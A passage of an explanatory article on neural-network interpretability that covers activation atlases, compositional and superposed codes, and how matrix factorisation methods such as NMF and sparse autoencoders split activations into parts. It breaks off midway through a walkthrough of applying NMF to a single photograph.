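# Can matrix factorisation show how neural activations are composed?

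## Where does the question come from?

Matrix factorisation methods rewrite a large table of numbers, at least approximately, as the product of two simpler tables. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained neural networks, apply these methods to activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. They want to find parts that add up to those numbers and that people can understand, both singly and in combination. An early statement of the problem appears in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), by Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, who built a map of what a layer of an image network represents. Near the end of the article, they acknowledged that the map does not show how its contents combine, and guessed that matrix factorisation might help.

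### Neurons, channels and directions

The network they mapped is InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced it in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*. It sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, such as "fireboat" and "streetcar", and it won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet challenge, an image recognition contest.

The basic unit of InceptionV1 is the neuron. A neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. This output is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights, adjusting them to improve the network's classifications. InceptionV1 has 22 layers with weights. Most of them are grouped into larger blocks with names such as mixed3b, mixed4c and mixed5b, and interpretability researchers usually treat each block as one layer. Carter (2019),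 a Google post with the same title as the atlas article, gives examples of what neurons might respond to. One might react to a dog's ear, and another, in an earlier layer, to a high-contrast vertical line.

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same neuron at every position of a grid that covers the image. A neuron together with all its positions forms a channel. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) presents a layer's output as a cube, with position in the image along two axes and the channels along the third. At mixed4c, about halfway through the network, the grid has 14 by 14 positions and there are 512 channels. The 512 numbers at one position, one for each channel, are that position's activation vector, so a single photograph yields 196 vectors. Stacked as rows, the vectors from many photographs form an activation matrix.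 Each column belongs to one channel, which most writers loosely call a neuron.

An activation vector is also a point in a 512-dimensional space, where one can move along lines other than the 512 axes. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) define a direction as a linear combination, or weighted sum, of neurons in a layer, with a single neuron as the simplest case.

### Pictures of what a neuron responds to

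A list of 512 numbers means nothing to a human reader. Feature visualisation turns such numbers back into images. In the version that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe, the procedure starts with an image of random noise. A computer works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation of the chosen neuron, changes the pixels so as to raise it, and repeats this for thousands of steps. With some added constraints, without which the image fills up with high-frequency noise, recognisable material appears: curves, fur, eyes. The same procedure works for any direction, since a weighted combination of neurons is as easy to maximise as one neuron. (How far anyone should trust such images is a separate matter.)

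The images showed that single neurons are often poor units of analysis. One neuron in mixed4e responds to cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues later examined the same neuron and concluded that it responds to whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than to some subtle property that cats and cars share. Other directions in activation space might be better units, but there are infinitely many of them. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random directions often look interpretable, though less often than neurons do, and wrote that they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions".

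### How an activation atlas works

To build the atlas, Carter and colleagues look only at combinations of neurons that occur when the network processes real photographs, which avoids the problem of choosing which combinations to study.

1. They feed one million photographs, chosen at random from the ImageNet training data, through the network up to the layer of interest.
2. From each photograph they keep the activation vector at one random position, staying away from the edges of the image. For mixed4c this gives an activation matrix with a million rows and 512 columns.
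3. They lay the million vectors out on a flat surface with UMAP, a method of dimension reduction. Such methods, as *UMAP* (2018) explains, look for a low-dimensional version of high-dimensional data that preserves the structure relevant to the user. Here that means that similar activation vectors tend to land near each other.
4. They draw a grid over the layout and average all the activation vectors that fall within the same cell. The averaging uses the full vectors of 512 numbers; the flat layout only decides which vectors belong together.
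5. They run feature visualisation on each average and put the resulting image in its cell.

The last step changes the usual procedure slightly because the target is now a whole vector. The score for a candidate image is the dot product between its activation vector and the target, multiplied by a power of the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine factor favours images that match the target's proportions among the neurons, whereas a plain dot product could favour an image for strong activation alone. *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019) reuses the method and raises the cosine to the fourth power. Each cell is also labelled with the class that its average vector supports most, according to a linear approximation of the later layers.

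Carter and colleagues explain the purpose of the atlas by comparing neurons to letters. The 26 letters of the alphabet provide a basis for English, but the words people commonly make from them show far more about what English can express. The atlas is likewise meant to show common combinations of neurons.

At mixed4c these are quite legible. Animal heads are in one corner of the map. Below them are fur, then legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then bare ground, which gradually changes into beaches and open water. Lettering, people and fruit have their own regions elsewhere.

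The class "fireboat" best illustrates what the atlas does well. Carter and colleagues fade out every part of the map in proportion to how little it supports that class. In mixed4d, a middle layer, separate clusters stay visible, which they summarise as windows + crane + water = "fireboat". The windows cluster supports "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", so the two classes share a part, and water helps tell them apart. Similarly, the sand and water in sandbars are distinct in mixed4c and appear fused into a single activation in mixed5b, the last of these layers before the classification.

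There is some evidence that these images correspond to things the network uses, because they suggested changes to photographs that altered its classifications. In the atlas for "great white shark", one image looks like a baseball, apparently because red stitching resembles an open mouth with teeth. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's classification to "great white shark". The researchers tried ten such patches on 1,000 training images, and about two in five attempts produced the intended wrong class. OpenAI's companion statement, *Introducing activation atlases*, reports a 45% success rate for adding noodles to make the network classify a frying pan as a wok, and up to 93% for other attacks. The team picked the patches by hand, tested only one network, and says that not every comparison between classes reveals such a weakness.

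### What the map loses

One of several limitations that Carter and colleagues list in their technical notes concerns composition. They observe that any activation vector is a mixture of a few hundred neurons and that the number of possible mixtures grows exponentially. Even if each of the 512 neurons in mixed4c could only be on or off, there would be 2 to the power of 512 patterns, a number with 155 digits. Sampling deals with this by keeping only patterns that photographs produce. But the map shows each pattern only as a whole, and Carter and colleagues write that atlases "completely lose the original compositional structure".

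The map does show parts of the fireboat scene, because windows, crane and water mostly lie in different places in a photograph. They therefore belong to different activation vectors, which later layers combine. This is consistent with the loss, which concerns composition inside one activation vector, where the 512 numbers at a single position represent several things at once.

In a simplified case, a layer might have one direction for each of ten colours and one for each of ten shapes, and represent an object by adding its colour direction to its shape direction. Twenty directions would then account for a hundred kinds of object. An atlas of that layer would contain up to a hundred images, depending on which objects were in the sample, but it would not show the twenty directions. Red objects might be scattered over ten distant cells with nothing to connect them. If the sample included no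 blue cones, the atlas would have no cell for them, and a reader could not work out from the other cells how the layer would represent one.

Carter and colleagues reach the same conclusions in general terms. The atlas gives readers little help in thinking about new combinations of directions. It also cannot show many of the connections between distant regions, and it flattens local structure into two dimensions. The team did find smooth paths across the map that look like meaningful directions, such as one where the number of people in the frame increases and another where plants become blurrier. But they drew these paths on the finished two-dimensional layout, and they warn that they do not know how the paths run in the original space. A path that looks like "more people" on the map may therefore not be a direction that can be added to another activation vector.

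The article's metaphors show how unsettled the matter was. The introduction describes neurons as letters and the atlas as a display of words, while the closing discussion describes the atlas as an alphabet of simple concepts that the network combines into more complex ones. Both descriptions have some merit, because each layer can build on what the previous one assembled, but they don't specify which directions within a given layer are its parts.

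The atlas has other weaknesses that make it even harder to read parts off the map. The result depends on the sample of photographs, the settings of the layout method and the size of the grid, and a badly chosen grid can hide important features inside an average. *TopoAct* (2019), which proposes a different way of exploring activations, argues that averaging within a low-dimensional layout may introduce errors because the layout distorts which vectors are neighbours. Carter and colleagues had tried clustering the activation vectors directly, without the layout, using k-means and two other algorithms, but judged the resulting images worse and less interpretable. Even better clusters would not have recovered the composition, because a method like k-means assigns each activation vector to one group, so a red circle goes with the red things, with the circles or into a group of its own.

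### The guess about matrix factorisation

Unlike clustering, factorisation can describe one activation vector as a certain amount of one part plus a certain amount of another. It approximates the activation matrix A as U times W transposed. W holds a set of directions, or atoms, and U holds the coefficients, which give the amount of each atom in each row of A.

Carter and colleagues say that composition is tied to the high dimensionality of activation space, which makes it hard to show on a flat page. They mention two partial attempts, one of them an earlier diagram in which readers could add pairs of neurons. They "vaguely suspect" that "clever use of matrix factorization" might offer a way through, but "do not yet know how". They do not say what constraints the factorisation should obey, how many atoms it should return or how to draw the result. Some of the same researchers had used factorisation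 a year earlier, in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, to group neurons for one image at a time, but those groups did not carry over to other images, and an atlas needs parts that a million images can share.

Work on the problem has continued, much of it on language models. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025), for instance, applies a variant of matrix factorisation to layers of these models. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) still describes it as an open challenge to turn what researchers know about the geometry of activations into practical tools for decomposing them.

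To do what the atlas could not, a factorisation has to meet two requirements. First, its directions must combine. If one stands for "red" and another for "circle", their sum must represent a red circle, and the later layers of the network must treat it as one. Second, a person must be able to understand both the parts and the combinations. Neurons meet the arithmetic part of the first requirement, since every activation vector is a sum of neurons, but they can fail the second, as the neuron for cats and cars shows. People can read many of the images in an atlas at a glance, but nothing in its construction ensures that the sum of two cells' average vectors represents anything in the network. Most factorisation algorithms only minimise the error with which U and W reproduce A, and a small error doesn't guarantee that the atoms combine or that anyone can understand them.

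## What makes directions in activation space combinable?

A factorisation can recover a direction for "red" only if the layer has one, and a layer can represent red objects without one. In 1989 the neuroscientist Thorpe illustrated different ways to represent coloured shapes with a few imaginary codes. Olah's informal note *Distributed Representations* (2023) uses the same codes to separate two ideas that people tend to confuse when they call a representation "distributed". The distinction matters for any search for directions that combine.

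### Four codes for a green square

The neurons in Thorpe's examples are either on or off. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses a version with four colours and four shapes, which makes sixteen objects.

The codes differ in what a linear readout can select from them. A linear readout takes a weighted sum of the activations, as a neuron in the next layer does, and tests whether the total exceeds a threshold. It therefore shows what the network can pick out in one step. Researchers also fit linear readouts, called linear probes, to find out whether a layer contains a piece of information.

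The local code has one neuron for each pair of colour and shape, sixteen in all. A green square activates only the "green square" neuron. A linear readout can select any set of objects by giving a weight of 1 to the neurons for those objects and 0 to the rest. Olah's example is a neuron that responds to black circles and white triangles, and not to black triangles or white circles. But if the layer has no neuron for green squares, it cannot represent a green square, however many green circles and red squares the training data contained.

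The compositional code, which Thorpe called "semi-local", has one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, eight in all. A green square switches on "green" and "square". A readout can select everything green or everything square, or it can select only green squares by adding the two neurons' activations and setting the threshold at 1.5. It cannot make Olah's selection of black circles and white triangles without black triangles or white circles. A black circle and a white triangle together use the same four neurons as a black triangle and a white circle, so the two pairs have the same combined total. The first two objects therefore can't both be above the threshold while the other two are both below it. However, the code can represent new combinations without adding neurons. A layer with a "green" neuron and a "square" neuron already has an activation vector for green squares, even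 if none has ever occurred.

The dense code needs only four neurons, because four neurons have sixteen on-off patterns. A green square might switch on the first, third and fourth neurons, and the pattern for a green circle need not be similar. A readout can still pick out any single object, but Olah points out that it cannot select most colours or shapes, since nothing groups the four green patterns together. The code also cannot represent intermediate cases, such as a purple square with rounded corners. Each new combination would need its own pattern, and all sixteen are taken.

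In the mixed code, which Thorpe calls "semi-distributed", each colour and each shape switches on several neurons. Olah writes it as A+B=Green and D+E=Square, so a green square switches on A, B, D and E. Neuron A means little by itself, because other colours use it too, but the direction A+B means green. A readout can select a colour by adding its two neurons and requiring both to be on. Colours and shapes still combine freely, and the code can use fewer neurons than colours, since four neurons form six pairs, enough for six colours. But if green uses the first two neurons and purple the last two, an object that is both green and purple switches on all four, so the readouts for all six colours turn on.

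Olah concludes that the codes differ in whether they use composition and whether they use superposition. Composition means representing an object through independent features, such as its colour and its shape. Superposition means storing more features than there are neurons, in overlapping patterns. The local code uses neither, the compositional code uses only composition, the dense code uses only superposition (its features are whole objects), and the mixed code uses both.

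A neuron can respond to many things without superposition. Elhage and colleagues note that every neuron can help represent every input even when there are no more features than neurons. If the feature directions are at right angles, a linear readout works as well as it would with one neuron per feature.

### Why composition and superposition compete

Olah explains the tension between the two by counting activation patterns. A layer with m on-off neurons has 2 to the power of m patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, there are 2 to the power of n combinations, and each needs its own pattern, so n cannot exceed m. If no two items ever occur together, each needs only one pattern, so the layer can represent 2 to the power of m items. Twenty neurons can therefore represent up to 20 features that combine freely, or up to 1,048,576 items that never occur together.

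Most features that interest researchers lie somewhere between these extremes. They do combine, but any one input contains only a few of them, which is what it means for features to be sparse. Combinations of many features hardly ever occur, and their patterns are available for storing something else. With at most two features present at a time, twenty neurons have enough patterns for 1,447 features. (This is only a count of patterns, and doesn't guarantee that the next layer could read them.)

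Real activations are graded, and a feature corresponds to a direction instead of an on-off pattern, but the trade-off is similar. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress artificial features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct them. When all 20 features were always present and the network had five numbers to store them in, it kept the five most important features and dropped the others. As the features became sparser, it stored more than five, at first by placing two features on the same line, pointing in opposite directions. A readout that turns negative totals into zero can then recover either feature, and it fails only when both are present. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of inputs, both are present in one input in 10,000. A purely linear version of the network never stored more features than it had numbers.

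Superposition requires more neurons when more features are present at once. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculate how many neurons a layer needs to store N features when at most k are present. If later processing can be arbitrarily complicated, a number proportional to k log(N/k) is enough, a classical result from compressed sensing. If each feature must be readable with a linear readout, about k² log N neurons suffice, and they prove that the true requirement is not much lower. Linear readouts need more neurons because of interference. A readout for one feature also picks up a little of every other feature present, so each overlap must be smaller than the tolerable error divided by k, and keeping overlaps that small takes more neurons.

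For a fixed k, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons. But Elhage and colleagues point out that if each feature occurs in a constant share of inputs, adding features also raises k, the number present at once. The number of features can then grow only in proportion to the number of neurons, by a factor that depends on how sparse the features are.

### What sparsity implies for a search for directions

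A search for the features of such a layer must allow for more atoms than neurons, and for atoms that are not at right angles to each other. Methods that return at most one atom per neuron therefore can't find all the features. Sparsity is also the main clue to finding the right atoms, because only a few of them should be needed to rebuild each activation vector. Computer scientists call this search dictionary learning, and neuroscientists call it sparse coding. Elhage and colleagues think it is probably the most natural way to formulate the problem.

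Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give conditions under which this clue is enough. They assume that each activation vector is a sum of at most K feature directions and that the data contain every combination of K features in sufficiently varied amounts. These combinations make the directions identifiable, because no other suitable dictionary of the same size can rebuild every vector exactly with at most K atoms. A smaller dictionary can do so only by using at least 2K atoms for some vectors.

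Peng and colleagues give the example of a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word until the person sees a tree without a sidewalk. They then need a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the sidewalk part, which is no better than having "sidewalk" and "tree". "Sidewalktree" corresponds to a conjunction atom, one that stands for a whole combination. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that if trees and sidewalks never appeared apart, no method could tell from the data that they were two features. Any search over activations is limited in this way by the inputs fed to the network.

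The theorem assumes the features exist, and real data don't contain every combination. It therefore cannot show that a particular layer has a compositional code, and testing for one is harder than it looks.

### What a linear probe can prove

Decoding an attribute with a linear probe shows that the information is there, but does not prove composition. In the local code, a probe for red objects works perfectly by giving a weight of 1 to "red circle", "red square" and the other red neurons. Olah argues that this code still has no "red" feature. The layer represents only whole objects, and the probe's weights group four of them as red.

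A stricter check leaves some combinations out when fitting the probe. If a probe for red is fitted without any red squares, it will still recognise them later in the compositional code. In the local code it will miss them, because it won't have learned to give weight to the "red square" neuron. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) tests image networks this way, fitting probes on 10% of all combinations and measuring their accuracy on others.

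Even when a feature exists, the direction that reads it may differ from the direction that represents it. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with "cat" and "happy". To add numbers to their example, suppose a layer with two neurons represents "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1). Subtracting the second neuron's activation from the first's gives the amount of "cat" regardless of happiness, so the probe direction for "cat" is (1, −1). The second neuron's activation alone gives the amount of "happy", so the probe direction for "happy" is (0, 1). Someone who mistook (1, −1) for the direction that represents "cat" and added it to an activation vector would raise "cat" by 2 and lower "happy" by 1. A factorisation needs the directions that represent features, because those are the ones that add up to the activation vector.

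### Additivity, causal effect and legibility

Checking whether directions combine requires testing both their additivity and their causal effect. A third test, legibility, checks whether people can understand them. It is easy to mistake results on one test for results on another.

Additivity concerns only the activations. The activation vector for a red circle should be close to the sum of a "red" direction, a "circle" direction and an average that all the objects share. So going from a blue circle to a red circle should change the activations in the same way as going from a blue square to a red square. In word embeddings, the vectors that language programs use for words, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" famously lands near "queen".

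Uselis and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect additivity. They require that linear readouts fitted to a permitted subset of combinations classify all combinations correctly, and that the readouts' probabilities don't depend on which permitted subset is used. For attributes with two values each and a standard training procedure, they prove that each representation must be a sum with one term per attribute. Changes in different attributes must also be at right angles to each other, for example a change of colour and a change of shape. With k attributes of n values each, such a code needs only n × k vectors to represent all n^k combinations.

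They also show that linear readouts for k attributes need at least k dimensions, however many values each attribute has. This resembles Olah's limit on freely combining features. The values of one attribute can fit into a few dimensions because they exclude one another, as the colours do in the mixed code. The requirement that the choice of subset make no difference is strict, and the authors call it an idealisation.

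Actual networks meet the additivity condition only in part, and a partial score is hard to interpret. One common measure is the share of the variation among activation vectors that the sums account for. The sixteen-neuron local code scores 0.4 even though it has no colour or shape features. This is because the average vector for red objects plus the average vector for circles is largest at the "red circle" neuron, so the sum somewhat resembles the true activation vector. Uselis and colleagues report 0.4 to 0.6 for pretrained image networks, against 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. They project and rescale the vectors first, so their figures are not directly comparable with the local code's score.

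For directions to combine in their causal effect, adding the "red" and "circle" directions to an activation vector should change the network's output as if the input contained a red circle. Bau (2024) describes a strict version of this requirement in the course notes *Geometry of Distributed Representations*. In this version, by Park, Choe and Veitch, a concept is a change, such as from male to female, and two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. Male to female and English to French are separable, but English to French and English to Russian are not. A direction represents a concept only if adding it leaves the probabilities of all causally separable concepts unchanged, so a "red" direction that also made objects rounder would not count.

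A layer can satisfy additivity but fail on causal effect. Suppose a layer has the compositional code, but the network sorts shapes, and later layers give the colour neurons a weight of zero. Every activation vector is still exactly the sum of its parts, but adding "red" doesn't change the network's output.

The reverse can happen in the local code. If all neurons start at zero and we add 0.5 to each of the four red neurons and 0.5 to each of the four circle neurons, the "red circle" neuron reaches 1, because it belongs to both groups, and the other six reach 0.5. If later layers ignore anything below 0.75, the network will respond exactly as it does to a red circle. But a real red circle activates only the "red circle" neuron, so its activation vector is not the sum of the two directions. Successful steering with two directions at once therefore does not prove that the layer composes its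 representations from them.

A combination is legible if a person who knows what each part stands for can predict what the whole stands for. Suppose a layer codes colours as a screen does. The activation vector for a yellow object is the sum of a "red" and a "green" direction, and later layers treat that sum as yellow. This layer meets the criteria of additivity and causal effect, but someone who had only the labels "red" and "green" would probably expect an object in two colours. Legibility depends partly on what the reader knows, so measuring it requires people, or at least a stand-in for them.

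### Recombination, hierarchy and image parts

Papers call at least three different things compositional. The one discussed so far is free recombination, in which any value of one attribute can go with any value of another. The tests of additivity and causal effect apply to it directly. But free recombination does not determine which attribute belongs to which object when there are several objects. For example, a red circle next to a blue square activates the same four neurons as a blue circle next to a red square.

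Hierarchical features differ because one always accompanies the other. Monday is a weekday, so a "weekday" feature is present whenever a "Monday" feature is, and there are no examples of Monday without "weekday" to compare. A layer might represent Monday as "weekday" plus whatever sets Monday apart, or give it a single direction of its own. Both describe the same activations, and a method that rewards using few atoms will tend to find the single direction. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that learn to rebuild activations from a few active atoms out of a large set. As they get larger, several narrow atoms often replace a broad one, and the reward for using few atoms may help explain why.

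Peng and colleagues treat hierarchy as a separate case in their theory, and predict that the broad atoms return once the set of atoms is large enough. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 atoms on text representations and checked three hierarchies: prefixes, geography and species. At every level of all three, recovery was best at one of the two largest sizes. As the number of atoms grew, some broad features became harder to find and then reappeared. This is evidence that broad and narrow atoms can coexist, but it is little evidence of whether independent attributes recombine.

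Image parts, such as a dog's ear and snout, are a third case. Like the fireboat's windows, crane and water, they usually belong to different activation vectors, so they don't show whether any single vector is a sum of directions. In a deeper layer, however, one position can cover the whole head. Its activation vector might then be the sum of an "ear" and a "snout" direction, or the layer might have a separate direction for dog heads. The sum would be the same if the snout were above the ears, so a network that distinguishes that arrangement from a normal head needs something besides those two directions.

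## How does matrix factorisation split activations into parts?

A factorisation replaces the activation matrix A with a table of coefficients, U, and a table of atoms, W. If A has n rows and p columns and there are k atoms, U is n by k and W is p by k, with one atom in each column. Multiplying U by Wᵀ (W with its rows and columns swapped) rebuilds every activation vector as a weighted sum of atoms:

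row i of A ≈ Uᵢ₁ × atom 1 + Uᵢ₂ × atom 2 + … + Uᵢₖ × atom k

The methods look for the U and W that minimise the squared error, ‖A − UWᵀ‖², which is the sum of the squares of every entry in A − UWᵀ. Many pairs of U and W can reach the same error, so the result depends heavily on the constraints that a method adds. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that several techniques for analysing image networks solve this problem under different constraints. The table extends its list of techniques.

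| Method | Atoms (W) | Coefficients (U) |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | at right angles to each other, each of length 1 | any numbers |
| k-means clustering | any numbers | a single 1 in each row, otherwise 0 |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | any numbers | as statistically independent as possible |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | 0 or positive | 0 or positive |
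| Semi-NMF | any numbers | 0 or positive |
| Sparse dictionary learning | usually more atoms than neurons | only a few non-zero in each row |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | usually more atoms than neurons | few non-zero, 0 or positive, computed by a trained encoder |

### The constraints in a small example

Suppose a layer has four neurons. Fur activates the first two and eyes activate the last two. In a photograph, a position that shows only fur has the activation vector (1, 1, 0, 0), one that shows only an eye has (0, 0, 1, 1), and one that shows an eye surrounded by fur has (1, 1, 1, 1).

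With two atoms, k-means has to group the third vector with one of the others. If it joins the fur vector, the atom for that group is their average, (1, 1, ½, ½), which matches neither. A third atom removes the error, but it is a conjunction atom for furry eyes. Fel and colleagues see this as the method's main limitation. An advantage is that every atom is an average of real activation vectors, so it stays close to what the network produces.

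PCA returns (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, ½, −½, −½), or "fur plus eye" and "fur minus eye". Their sum is the fur vector, their difference is the eye vector, and twice the first atom gives both together. The error is zero, and by a classical theorem no other method with the same number of atoms can have a smaller squared error. But nothing in the photograph corresponds to "fur minus eye". (Most versions of PCA first subtract the average activation vector, which gives the same two directions here.) PCA also favours whatever varies, so it may miss the dog's head in a set of photographs that all contain one, as Fel and colleagues point out.

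NMF returns the atoms (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and the furry eye has a coefficient of 1 on each. This is the only exact solution with two non-negative atoms, apart from changes to their order and scale.

The constraints increase the error on real activations. Fel and colleagues compared these three methods on ten classes of photographs, with 16,000 images per class. In the second-to-last layer of ResNet50, another image network, the relative error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. The share of coefficients set to zero was 0% for PCA, 44% for NMF and 95% for k-means. NMF therefore used fewer atoms per row than PCA, with only a slightly larger error.

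ICA typically starts by reducing the data with PCA. Many sets of atoms then fit equally well, and ICA chooses the one whose coefficients are closest to independent, so that knowing one coefficient tells you as little as possible about the rest. Independence seems right for colours and shapes that recombine freely, but it is less suitable for the parts of an object. Lee and Seung (1999), in *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization*, note that parts tend to occur together. When they used ICA to make the coefficients for photographs of faces independent, the atoms were whole faces.

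### How NMF finds its atoms

The standard way to calculate an NMF is to start with random positive numbers in both tables and improve them in turn. Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, gave two simple rules for this. In the notation used here, they are:

U ← U × (AW) / (UWᵀW)

W ← W × (AᵀU) / (WUᵀU)

The multiplications and divisions outside the brackets work entry by entry. In the first rule, the top of the fraction is the dot product of an atom with the real activation vector, and the bottom is the dot product of the same atom with the current reconstruction. If the atom matches the real vector better than it matches the reconstruction, the fraction is greater than 1 and the coefficient grows. When the reconstruction is perfect, every fraction equals 1 and nothing changes.

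In the two-neuron layer from the previous section, "cat" is (1, 0) and "happy" is (1, 1). Suppose the activation vector is (3, 1), the atoms are already correct and both coefficients start at 1, so the reconstruction is (2, 1). The dot products with the activation vector are 3 for "cat" and 4 for "happy", and those with the reconstruction are 2 and 3. Multiplying each coefficient by the ratio of its two dot products gives 3/2 for "cat" and 4/3 for "happy". This step reduces the squared error from 1 to about 0.14, and with more steps the coefficients approach the correct values, 2 and 1.

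The rules never produce a negative entry. A, U and W start with no negative numbers, so the numerator and denominator of each fraction are sums of non-negative products, and multiplying a non-negative entry by such a fraction leaves it non-negative. An entry of zero stays at zero, so the starting values must be positive.

Ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest, can push an entry of U below zero because its step adds a multiple of AW − UWᵀW. Lee and Seung show that their rule is the same step with a separate step size for each entry, U / (UWᵀW). With this size, the subtracted part cancels the old value and only the product remains. These steps are not small, so a separate proof is needed that they never increase the error. The proof uses a simpler curve that touches the error at the current value and lies on or above it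 everywhere else. Moving to the lowest point of that curve therefore cannot raise the error. *Lee and Seung (2000)'s Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Cho, 2025) works through the proof in more detail.

The process is only guaranteed to find a solution that small changes can't improve, which may not be the best one. Different starting values can lead to different atoms.

### Why non-negativity tends to give parts

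In the best-known demonstration, from 1999, Lee and Seung used three methods to rebuild 2,429 face images of 19 by 19 pixels, each time from 49 atoms. The atoms from vector quantisation (another name for k-means) were typical whole faces. Those from PCA also covered the whole face, and some looked like distorted faces. In each NMF atom, most pixels were zero and the rest formed a facial part, such as a mouth or nose. Different atoms often showed different versions of the same part.

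Lee and Seung attribute the difference to cancellation. In PCA, an atom can contain the wrong mouth for a particular face because another atom can subtract it. In NMF, no atom can remove what another adds to a pixel. An atom is therefore only useful for images that contain everything in it, which favours small atoms that many images share.

The same applies to text. Given a table of word counts from encyclopedia articles and 200 atoms, NMF placed "lead" in one atom with "metal" and "copper" and in another with "person" and "rules". It rebuilt the article on the United States Constitution by adding atoms together, including one with "supreme" and "court" and one with "president" and "congress".

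Lee and Seung do not claim that non-negativity is sufficient. They expect the method to have trouble with objects seen from very different angles or with many moving parts, and they note that it does not learn how the parts relate to each other. "Part" also means something different for activations than for pixels. A part of a face image is a set of pixels that are bright together, usually in one region. A part of an activation vector is a set of neurons that are active together, and these could represent a texture or a colour just as well as a region.

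### Layers with negative activations

NMF needs a table without negative numbers. InceptionV1's activations meet this requirement because its neurons replace negative totals with zero, a rule called ReLU. Most activations in transformers, the networks behind current language models, can be negative. The vectors that pass from one block of a transformer to the next have both positive and negative entries. Inside the blocks, many models use GELU, a smoother function than ReLU that can output small negative values. Ecco, a code library for inspecting language models, sets these values to zero before it applies NMF to GPT-2. This loses little information because GELU's output never falls below about −0.17. Doing the same to the vectors between blocks would discard much of their information.

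Semi-NMF avoids the problem by dropping the constraint on the atoms. *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2008) derives it from k-means. In k-means, each row of U has a single 1, which marks the group the row belongs to. Semi-NMF instead allows any non-negative coefficients, so a row can belong to several groups to different degrees.

The algorithm starts from a k-means solution and adds 0.2 to every coefficient so that none is stuck at zero. It then alternates between calculating the best atoms for a fixed U, W = AᵀU(UᵀU)⁻¹, and updating U for a fixed W with a multiplicative rule. The rule separates positive and negative numbers so that the numerator and denominator of its fraction stay non-negative. On a small table with five rows and seven columns, the remaining error was 0.27944, compared with 0.27940 without sign constraints.

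Such a small effect also means that the constraint rules out little. Atoms with negative entries can cancel each other's contributions to a neuron, so Lee and Seung's reason to expect parts is weaker for semi-NMF than for NMF. The coefficients are still non-negative, so each atom is either absent or present in a positive amount. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features*, the language-model study mentioned earlier, uses semi-NMF.

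Ding and colleagues also propose a stricter version, convex NMF, in which each atom must be a weighted combination of data points, with no negative weights. These atoms resemble the average vectors in the cells of an activation atlas, except that several of them can add up to one row. In the same example, the error rose to 0.30877 with convex NMF.

### More atoms than neurons

Sign constraints don't help when a layer stores more features than it has neurons. PCA cannot return more than p atoms, because a space of p dimensions has at most p directions at right angles to each other. NMF can return more, but nothing in its objective makes them useful. With one atom per neuron, it can already rebuild A perfectly by using A itself as the table of coefficients, so extra atoms cannot reduce the error.

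Sparse dictionary learning adds a penalty for using atoms. A common version minimises the squared error plus a constant times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Using single neurons as the atoms is then usually a poor solution, because a feature spread over 50 neurons would need 50 atoms where one would do. The atoms also need a fixed length. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains that otherwise, doubling every atom and halving every coefficient would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

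Classical sparse coding finds the coefficients by solving a separate optimisation problem for every activation vector. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) contrasts this with the SAE, which trains a small network, the encoder, to produce the coefficients in one pass. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form. For an activation vector x, the coefficients are

c = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

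W_enc is a table of weights, and b_dec and b_enc are constants learned in training. Each coefficient is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations, shifted by a constant, with negative results set to zero. The SAE then rebuilds x as the sum of the atoms times their coefficients, plus b_dec. An SAE resembles semi-NMF because its coefficients cannot be negative but its atoms can have entries of either sign. It adds the sparsity requirement, many more atoms and the encoder. The TopK variant drops the sparsity penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the largest coefficients for each input. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), one such SAE had 16 million atoms for activations from GPT-4.

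The encoder makes SAEs fast but limits which coefficients they can find. It can find the same coefficients as the full optimisation if the atoms are at right angles. When atoms overlap, as some must if there are more atoms than neurons, one weighted sum per atom may not be enough to find the best combination.

### Six groups for one photograph

Before SAEs became popular, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* applied NMF to a single image. A layer of InceptionV1 has tens of thousands of activations for one photograph, which is too much to take in at once, and showing only the channels or only the positions leaves out how the two are related. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues wanted a small number of groups that combine both, which they called neuron groups. They published the code in a notebook for Lucid, their library for visualising networks.

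The notebook's main example is a photograph of a dog and a cat, processed up to mixed4d.

1. At this layer there are 14 by 14 positions and 528 channels. The program flattens the positions into one list, which gives an activation matrix with 196 rows and 528 columns, or 103,488 numbers.
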